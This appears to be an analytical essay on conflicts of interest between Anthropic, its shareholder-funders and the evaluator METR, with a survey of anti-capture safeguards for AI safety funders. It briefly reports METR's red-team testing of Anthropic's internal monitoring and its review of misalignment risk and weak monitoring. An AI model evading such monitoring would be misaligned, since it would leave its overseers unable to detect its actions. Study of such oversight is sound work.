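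The two Forbes figures are also hard to reconcile. A 0.8% stake is worth $500 million only if Anthropic is worth $62.5 billion, and its valuation had reached six times that by February 2026. Either the November estimate relied on an old valuation or the stake is well below 0.8%. If Forbes had used a valuation as high as February's, the stake would be about 0.13% and would have been worth $1.3 billion in May. The stake was probably worth between $1.3 billion and $7.7 billion in May.

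Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets. If that figure excludes the Anthropic shares, they made up between 11% and 43% of the total at the May valuation, so Bass was probably wrong to call them the majority. He could be right by now, because a 0.8% stake would be worth about $11 billion at the offer price in Anthropic's November listing, or just over half of the total.

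The filing doesn't show whether Good Ventures holds the shares, because it names hundreds of public stocks but groups private investments under general headings. The couple also give through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts at other institutions. Moskovitz said the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit.

That answers the charge that he profits personally when Anthropic does well. But the foundation's budget can still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price for as long as it keeps the shares. Coefficient's grants to groups such as Redwood Research are therefore more exposed to AI valuations than Moskovitz's Facebook fortune would suggest.

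Good Ventures would survive Anthropic's collapse. Forbes India puts Dustin Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, on top of roughly $10 billion in the foundation. Even if the Anthropic shares became worthless, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, would have about $21 billion left, roughly 35 times what they gave away in fiscal 2025.

### Whether the money reaches METR

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, replied that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient. His answer is narrow because Coefficient recommends almost all of the couple's grants and Tuna chairs it. Bass's argument has a larger gap at the next step, the link between Coefficient or Good Ventures and METR.

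METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It thanks the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute, people from the trading firm Jane Street and several others. The list does not include Coefficient or Good Ventures, but it ends with "many others" and gives no amounts. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

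The amounts matter because METR has grown quickly. In 2024 the Audacious Project raised about $38 million for a joint project by METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million more in commitments from the previous six months. Bass's case would be much stronger if Good Ventures had supplied half of the new money than if it had supplied none.

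METR's list does include grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, also owns Anthropic shares. This is a shorter route from Anthropic shares to METR than the one Bass describes. Moskovitz helped fund the main round in 2026, so some of his money could also have reached METR through the fund if METR received a grant in that round.

According to its *Why donate?*, METR refuses donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, which rules out donations from Anthropic's staff. Its earlier policy was less strict. Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers.

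The current rule may still let Anthropic employees' money reach METR through pooled funds, because the fund managers, rather than the employees, would direct it there. METR has received money from Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds, and Transformer expects Longview to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. Transformer expects the same of Astralis, another METR donor, although Astralis says it takes no money from employees of major AI companies.

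Bass also argued that the same money pays for alarming coverage of AI through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and he had better evidence for this than for his claim about METR. Protos found $3.7 million in grants to Tarbell in Coefficient's public records, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, also discloses Coefficient as its primary funder. Tarbell says donors don't control its reporting. The grants to Tarbell don't show that Coefficient funds METR.

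### People and access

Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, has had roles at METR, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) and Anthropic. METR's page *Holden Karnofsky* describes him as a former unpaid adviser and discloses the marriage and the financial interest it gives him in Anthropic and OpenAI. An older version of the page, from when he was director of AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, lists him as a current adviser. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). He led work on the 2026 version of its safety policy, which recommends that companies have outside bodies review their safety claims.

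A person who has advised METR, helped run a major funder and then written Anthropic's policy on outside review has a clear conflict of interest, but that doesn't mean he influenced METR's findings. METR disclosed his family tie, and he no longer advises it.

METR depends on Anthropic most directly for access. AI companies give METR large amounts of free model use for evaluations, research and engineering. In October 2026 Anthropic also gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

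Under the terms, Anthropic can't block a METR report, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the request was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These terms are far better than METR's early ones. METR once said that its work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as auditing, partly because confidentiality agreements gave it no right to disclose what it found (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*).

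Still, METR is the only evaluator with this level of access, and Anthropic decides who gets it. Losing that access could harm METR more than a fall in Anthropic's share price, because money could not fully replace it. Suppose a harsh review cuts the share price by 10%, Anthropic shares are 43% of Good Ventures' assets, and Good Ventures supplies a quarter of METR's budget (an invented figure). If Good Ventures cut all its grants in proportion to its loss, METR would lose about 1% of its budget. If the review annoyed Good Ventures enough that it stopped funding METR, METR would lose 25%.

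### Influence without orders

The critics' best argument is that funding and career ties could influence METR even if nobody at Anthropic or Good Ventures puts pressure on it. People at METR know who supports the field, which companies provide access and where they might work next. They could sincerely choose gentler wording or a less awkward question without noticing the pattern. METR hires researchers who might otherwise join AI companies, and Barnes has acknowledged that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told The New Indian Express that nonprofits tend to reshape their programmes to suit the available money. She was talking about AI wealth in general, but the point could apply to evaluators too.

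METR's defenders can point out that it takes no payment from AI companies, refuses donations from their employees, has many other donors, and promises to disclose in its assessments any conflicts of interest it can't remove. It has also published findings that Anthropic would not have welcomed. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems automating research. Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access five months later, so this criticism evidently did not end METR's access.

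A critic could reply that Anthropic gains more from a respected evaluator's mild criticism than from praise nobody trusts. That is possible, but it makes the charge harder to test. Bass's theory is also hard to test. He claims that METR can't risk hurting Anthropic, but also that METR and its funders benefit from public fear of AI. A reassuring review would fit the first claim, and an alarming one would fit the second. He needed to say in advance what an independent METR would have published.

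### What the October review shows

Anthropic's next risk report gave METR's critics and defenders a specific case to argue about. It raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims people did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. METR published its review of that part of the report on 20 October.

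METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

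A company that controlled its reviewer would probably not have allowed a review this critical. Subtle influence is harder to rule out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider starts with a 10% chance that Anthropic controls METR's reviews, a 30% chance that it subtly influences them, and a 60% chance that METR is independent. A controlled METR would publish a review this critical 5% of the time, a subtly influenced one 50% of the time, and an independent one 60% of the time. After reading the review, the outsider should lower the chance of control from 10% to 1%, but the chance of subtle influence only from 30% to 29%, because a subtly influenced evaluator would often write much the same review.

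Subtle influence could have affected METR's overall verdict, the questions it asked or the problems it left out. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarized the review by saying that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic can quote the affirmation of low risk. METR may have agreed with Anthropic because the evidence supported that conclusion, but the review alone isn't enough to tell whether a reviewer with no ties to Anthropic would have called the risk "low", "moderate" or "unknown".

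The review's timing also weakens it as evidence, since it came out five weeks after Bass's post, when METR had an unusually strong reason to show its independence. The findings from March and May are better evidence because METR published them before the accusation.

Anthropic could also influence METR's reviews through METR's usual way of working. During METR's 2025 review of an earlier risk report, both organizations revised their documents as they exchanged comments (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)). Such exchanges correct mistakes, but they also let a company argue for milder wording. METR published two versions of its May 2026 review with an appendix on the differences, so outsiders can check some of the changes.

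### Records that would settle the open links

Good Ventures could settle the first two estimates by publishing how many Anthropic shares it holds, which legal entity owns them and when it has sold any. Its tax filings may eventually show part of this, because they list public stocks and Anthropic has been public since November 2026. The filings would not show shares held in a donor-advised fund.

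To clarify any link between its funding and Anthropic shares, METR would need to list every large donor by year and amount, including those behind the $71 million, and ask the pooled funds that support it where their money came from. Coefficient's public database is incomplete, so it can't be used to rule out a grant to METR. METR may be unable to publish all of this because its confidentiality rules cover funding and its relationships with AI companies (METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026)). An outside auditor could inspect the full list and publish only the share of METR's income that comes from people or foundations holding Anthropic stock.

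Assessing the personal ties requires knowing when Karnofsky advised METR, which decisions he discussed, and which METR reviewers own shares in an AI company or have applied to work at one. The useful records on access are the agreement with Anthropic, the value of the free model use, and every request to remove something from a report.

The last link is the hardest to settle because METR's drafts and Anthropic's comments on them would show whether findings became milder after the company objected, but not what METR's staff chose to leave out from the start. An auditor could look for such omissions by adapting the blind re-review. Evaluators with no ties to Anthropic or its shareholders would rate the evidence behind several METR reviews, and the auditor would compare their ratings with METR's. METR has also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, so the auditor could check whether METR was consistently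 gentler with Anthropic.

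## Safeguards against capture and what they cost

Each safeguard blocks one route to capture but leaves others open, and each has drawbacks. METR, for example, refuses payments from AI companies, yet critics still doubt its independence.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and recusal | Evaluators favouring a friend, an employer or their own investments | Expert knowledge |
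| Separating donors from selection | Donors picking or blocking projects | Donors' advice, and some donations |
| Pooled funds | One donor's departure ending the work | Fees and coordination |
| Separate tracks | One group of evaluators making every choice | Evaluators' time |
| Matching pledges | Grantees relying on one donor | Fundraising time and delay |
| Refusing company money | A company buying goodwill, or threatening to stop paying | Projects that go unfunded |
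| Multi-year grants and endowments | Donors punishing criticism at the next renewal | Less freedom to drop weak grantees |
| Publication rights | Companies burying results | Less access, slower negotiations |
| Selling shares | A funder losing money when a company does badly | Missed gains if the price rises |
| A reserve for critical work | Funders neglecting projects that challenge them | Some weaker grants |

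### Disclosure and recusal

Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, written before the organization became Coefficient Giving, shows how a large funder handles personal ties. Investigators list relatives, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and financial interests that could matter, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team decides how to handle each serious conflict. The investigator may have to tell the people who approve the grant, let an independent reviewer assess the grant, or stay out of it. The decision depends partly on whether another suitable reviewer is available, so a small team will probably recuse investigators less often.

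Disclosure takes little effort, but it relies on people reporting their own ties, and colleagues still have to judge how much to discount a conflicted opinion. An investigator with no AI shares could also have nothing to declare about a grant to audit Anthropic, even though Good Ventures, which would fund the grant, gains when Anthropic's shares rise.

Recusal goes further, but it removes the evaluator's knowledge along with the bias. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, measured both effects in 93,558 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant's work if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years.

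Li also needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications. Applicants for these grants often submit research that is nearly finished, and they tend to publish it even if rejected. She therefore counted citations to papers on the same topic that came out within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them.

Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by equal numbers of reviewers. Reviewers are more likely to have cited good scientists, so comparing cited applicants with uncited ones would have confused a connection to reviewers with quality. Some of the reviewers were permanent committee members, who have more influence, and others were temporary. The two groups of reviewers had similar scientific records, and so did the applicants they had cited.

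Having one more permanent member among the reviewers close to an applicant's work raised the applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Bias accounted for about 0.5 points of this, the same gain as from improving the proposal by a quarter of a standard deviation. But the committees also judged these applicants more accurately, so a close reviewer could hurt a weak proposal. An extra 100 citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 points when a permanent member was close to the work, compared with 0.67 points otherwise.

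Li then estimated that if the committees had treated these applicants like everyone else, about 2,500 decisions would have changed and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3% fewer citations and publications. The journal version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

The study is a good argument against excluding reviewers just because they work on similar topics. It is much weaker evidence about financial ties and friendships, because the NIH already barred applicants' co-authors, advisers and colleagues from taking part. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li says that bias may well outweigh expertise in financial regulation. NIH reviewers also favour many different subfields, so their biases may partly cancel out, whereas biases will add up if most of a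 fund's evaluators have ties to the same AI company.

In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warns that a field that looks like a club may also deter newcomers over time.

#### When recusal loses more than it gains

Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 2 units or 8, and the fund could get 5.5 units by spending the money elsewhere. One evaluator knows the true value but has a tie to the applicant, so she overstates it by 1 unit. The fund rejects the project if she reports 3 and pays for it if she reports 9, which yields 6.75 units on average. If she recuses herself, her colleagues know only that the project is worth 5 units on average, so they reject it and the fund gets 5.5 units, 1.25 fewer than with her biased report.

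If she overstated the value by 4 units, she would report 6 or 12. The fund would approve the project either way and get only 5 units on average, so recusal would gain half a unit. Recusal becomes the better choice once her exaggeration passes 3.5 units, because the bad version then looks better than the alternative.

Recusal therefore makes sense when an evaluator's tie is strong enough to get a bad project approved, or when someone without a tie knows nearly as much. A fund that lets conflicted evaluators answer questions, as SFF does, keeps some of their knowledge. It should ask them only for facts that others can check, because otherwise the other evaluators will still be relying on a conflicted colleague's word.

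### Keeping donors out of the selection

Recusal does nothing about a donor who influences the whole fund. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI promises that its $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project does not "influence the existing process" and says the money only lets the fund support, in the current round, more projects that have already passed review.

The dates support this for the first round. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* (2025) set a deadline of 10 September 2025 for first applications and promised decisions by 19 November. OpenAI announced its gift the following February. If the institute kept to its timetable, it had already judged the proposals by then, so OpenAI would have had little left to influence, and the institute could use the money to fund proposals further down its list. Private talks may have started before the announcement,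 however.

The second round has no such protection. It was due to open in summer 2026, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, and by then applicants and reviewers all knew who was paying. OpenAI could keep its promise and still stop giving if it disliked the results. The arrangement would be stronger if donors committed to several rounds in advance and the fund kept dated rankings and a record of its contacts with donors.

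Separation deprives the fund of some expertise, because OpenAI's researchers know things about advanced models that outside reviewers don't. The fund could ask them for written technical advice and show it to applicants, who could then correct any errors. Some donors will also refuse to give without a say in which projects are funded.

#### Pooling the money

The Alignment Project is also a pooled fund, so it could survive without OpenAI's fifth of the money.

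Pooling protects a fund less when donors can leave at short notice. If five donors each give $4 million a year and one threatens to quit over a $500,000 audit, standing firm could cost the fund eight times as much as the audit. Multi-year commitments would postpone that threat but also trap donors in a badly run fund. Lightcone Commons chose flexibility, which makes joining easy but gives grantees little security. Pooling also fails if the donors' wealth all comes from the same company.

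### Widening who decides and who pays

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried to diversify both its evaluators and its donors. According to its *S-Process Tracks*, SFF created the Freedom and Fairness tracks in 2024 because consensus can leave out values that mainly one political side champions. Each track has evaluators who hold that track's value.

The tracks changed who made the decisions, as MIRI's 2025 recommendation shows, but the Freedom evaluators also directed money outside their theme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that applications targeting freedom that year, alone or with fairness, received $11.8 million from all evaluators combined, while the Freedom evaluators alone directed $14 million.

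For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own evaluators and $2 million to $4 million. Tallinn was to pay for these rounds too, so extra tracks and rounds don't protect SFF from its main funder, who also decides how much to trust each evaluator. They also take evaluators' time. SFF told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work in 2026, so the six people on the two special tracks would together spend about 180 hours on a round.

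Another change in 2026 may narrow the range of projects again. The company that runs SFF's process asked a panel of nine organisations, all of which it had funded or worked with, to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants that might do harm. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says the panel's opinions are not binding, and attributes earlier statements that it could veto grants to a miscommunication.

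These organisations may spot dangers that evaluators miss. They may also be commenting on rivals, and five of the nine are anonymous. Evaluators see only how many members were for or against a grant. Funders can see each member's answer, so a member that hopes for more of Tallinn's money has a reason not to object to projects he likes.

#### Whether matching brings in independent money

SFF uses matching pledges to try to bring in other donors. A charity might receive $1 from SFF's funder for every $1 it raises elsewhere, up to a limit. Matching pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million SFF recommended in 2025, including $1.39 million of the $1.61 million for MIRI and nearly all of the money for the research organisation PIBBSS.

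Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets loose conditions for the outside donations that count toward a match. A donation can count even if the donor planned it before the matching pledge or never heard of the pledge. Donors can be companies or large foundations. SFF excludes only its own money, money that comes directly or indirectly from the round's funders, and money from any donors the charity chooses to leave out.

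SFF's software favours applicants who accept matching pledges, because it counts the outside donations they need to raise. Its published formula allows for pledges that charities fail to claim in full, but it includes no deduction for gifts that would have come anyway. Suppose a charity raises $500,000 to claim a pledge of the same size. If donors had already promised $300,000 of the money raised, and another $150,000 came from people who would otherwise have supported similar groups, the field gains only $50,000 in new outside money. If every dollar were equally useful, counting the full $500,000 would double the charity's score, whereas counting only the new $50,000 would raise it by 10%.

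The money that unlocks a match may not be independent either. In 2025, a grant from Coefficient could have unlocked Tallinn's money, leaving the charity dependent on the field's two best-known sources. Moskovitz became an SFF funder in 2026, so if SFF applies its rule as written, money from Good Ventures no longer counts. That would make the pledges a better test of outside support, but harder to claim. A gift from an AI company still counts, so matching could reward a charity for becoming more dependent on that company.

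Matching probably brings in some new donors, but the size of the pledges is a poor measure of how many. SFF could make this clearer by publishing the shares of matched money that came from first-time donors and from AI companies or their shareholders. Matching also favors popular charities. A group whose criticism has put off most other donors may be unable to claim its pledge, even if SFF's evaluators think highly of it.

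### Refusing company money

A fund or grantee can avoid depending on a company by turning down its money, but then some useful work won't happen. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced 60 projects funded by the Alignment Project, which has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If all of that money went to the 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, and refusing OpenAI's contribution would have meant about 12 fewer projects.

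If the extra projects are as good as the others, taking the money is worthwhile unless it reduces the value of every project's results by more than about 21%. A cryptography proof should lose almost no value, because other mathematicians can check it no matter who paid for it. An audit that declares OpenAI's model safe could easily lose more, since readers often have to trust the auditor's judgment.

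Those who favour refusing company money argue that a bigger budget can't restore an auditor's lost credibility. An auditor that has always refused the money can change its mind later, but once it accepts, it can never again say that it hasn't, and readers may go on doubting the reports it published while it was taking the money.

Refusing money from AI companies doesn't guarantee credibility, as the accusations against METR show, and an auditor that closes for lack of money can't protect anyone. The best compromise is probably for groups that judge companies to refuse those companies' money, and for groups whose work others can check independently to accept it. Even a strict rule is easy to get around if a company gives through a pooled fund or offers free computing instead of cash.

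### Making it safer to criticise

Multi-year grants let grantees criticise a funder without risking next year's salaries. Coefficient recommended three years of funding for FAR.AI, for example. The protection fades as renewal approaches, and a funder can weaken it from the start by making later payments conditional. Multi-year grants also make it harder for the funder to stop supporting a group that turns out to do poor work.

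An endowment removes the renewal problem but ties up far more money. A group that needs $5 million a year could run for three years on $15 million, but it would need a $125 million endowment if it spent 4% of the endowment each year. Funders who expect transformative AI soon and think early spending does the most good would find that hard to justify. A cheaper option is to guarantee a final year of funding, here $5 million, whenever a donor decides not to renew.

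Publication rights, such as those METR and Apollo Research have, protect the release of particular results. A good contract also sets a deadline for the company's requests to remove confidential details. Companies can still delay, ask for too many removals, or give the next project to another team. They may also offer less access to a team that insists on such terms.

A right to publish doesn't help if the money runs out before the study is finished, as it did in the sugar industry's rat experiment. Contracts should therefore guarantee enough money to finish the work. Researchers can also announce each study when it begins, so that outsiders notice if no results appear.

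### Selling shares

A foundation with most of its wealth in one AI company can sell some of the shares and buy a wider mix of investments. If the shares are half of its assets and it sells a tenth of the original holding each quarter, they will make up 30% of its assets after a year at steady prices. Fixing the schedule in advance keeps hopes and fears about the company from influencing each sale.

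Selling can be very expensive. Ignoring dilution from new shares, a foundation that found a buyer for $1 billion of Anthropic shares at the February 2026 valuation would have missed gains of up to $1.5 billion by May, money that could have funded a lot of safety work. If the price had collapsed, selling would have avoided the loss. Selling also does little to prevent capture if the foundation then buys shares in a rival AI company, and it doesn't remove friendships or career ties.

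### A reserve for work that challenges the funders

A fund can also set money aside for projects that examine its main donors or the companies they own. Evaluators without ties to those donors would choose the grants, or draw them by lottery from proposals that pass a basic check. SFF's Freedom Track partly resembles this, since it looks for ways to prevent concentrations of authority in companies as well as governments, but its money isn't reserved for criticism of SFF's funders.

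Reserving money for critics' projects may mean funding some weaker grants. Suppose a fund gives away $20 million a year, requires an expected impact of at least 0.5 units per $100,000, and reserves $2 million for critics. If their projects are worse and yield only 0.4 units per $100,000, the reserve loses 2 units compared with funding projects at the bar. If the fund had been undervaluing them and they yield 0.7, it gains 4. The reserve is therefore worth having if the chance of such a bias is above one in three. A funder could still undermine it by defining criticism narrowly or choosing evaluators who prefer mild critics.

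### Putting capture into the impact estimate

A fund that can't remove a risk of capture can still include it when comparing grants:

> adjusted impact = estimated impact × (1 − chance that a result is suppressed or discounted × share of value lost)

Suppose a project with access to a company's unreleased models scores 6 units. The fund estimates a 30% chance that the company will suppress the result or that readers will discount it. Either outcome would halve the project's value, so the adjusted score is 6 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5), or 5.1 units. An independent project that scores 5.5 units would therefore be the better choice.

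The ranking reverses if the chance of suppression or discounting is below one in six, or if the chance stays at 30% but the project would lose less than about 28% of its value. The fund therefore doesn't need an exact probability. It can ask how often the company has blocked or delayed results before, and whether the people who need the findings would trust them.

The fund can use the same calculation to value safeguards. If a publication agreement cut the 30% chance to 10%, the project with access would score 5.7 units, 0.6 more than without the agreement. But the fund would gain only 0.2 units, because it could get 5.5 from the independent project. If the delay and staff time needed to negotiate the agreement would take away more than 0.2 units, the fund should choose the independent project.

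Independence is also risky, because the company might dismiss findings from a team that never saw its unreleased models. A 10% chance of losing half the value this way would lower the independent team's score from 5.5 to about 5.2. The fund should also check how the original score of 6 was estimated. If the company's staff supplied it, it may be too high before any adjustment. If it already allows for readers' doubts, subtracting for them again would count them twice.

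Scoring grants one at a time also misses risks that the grants share. If ten projects depend on access to the same company's models, one change in the company's policy could damage all ten. A fund supporting those projects has a reason to choose an independent project even when it scores slightly lower, because the company couldn't affect that project's result.
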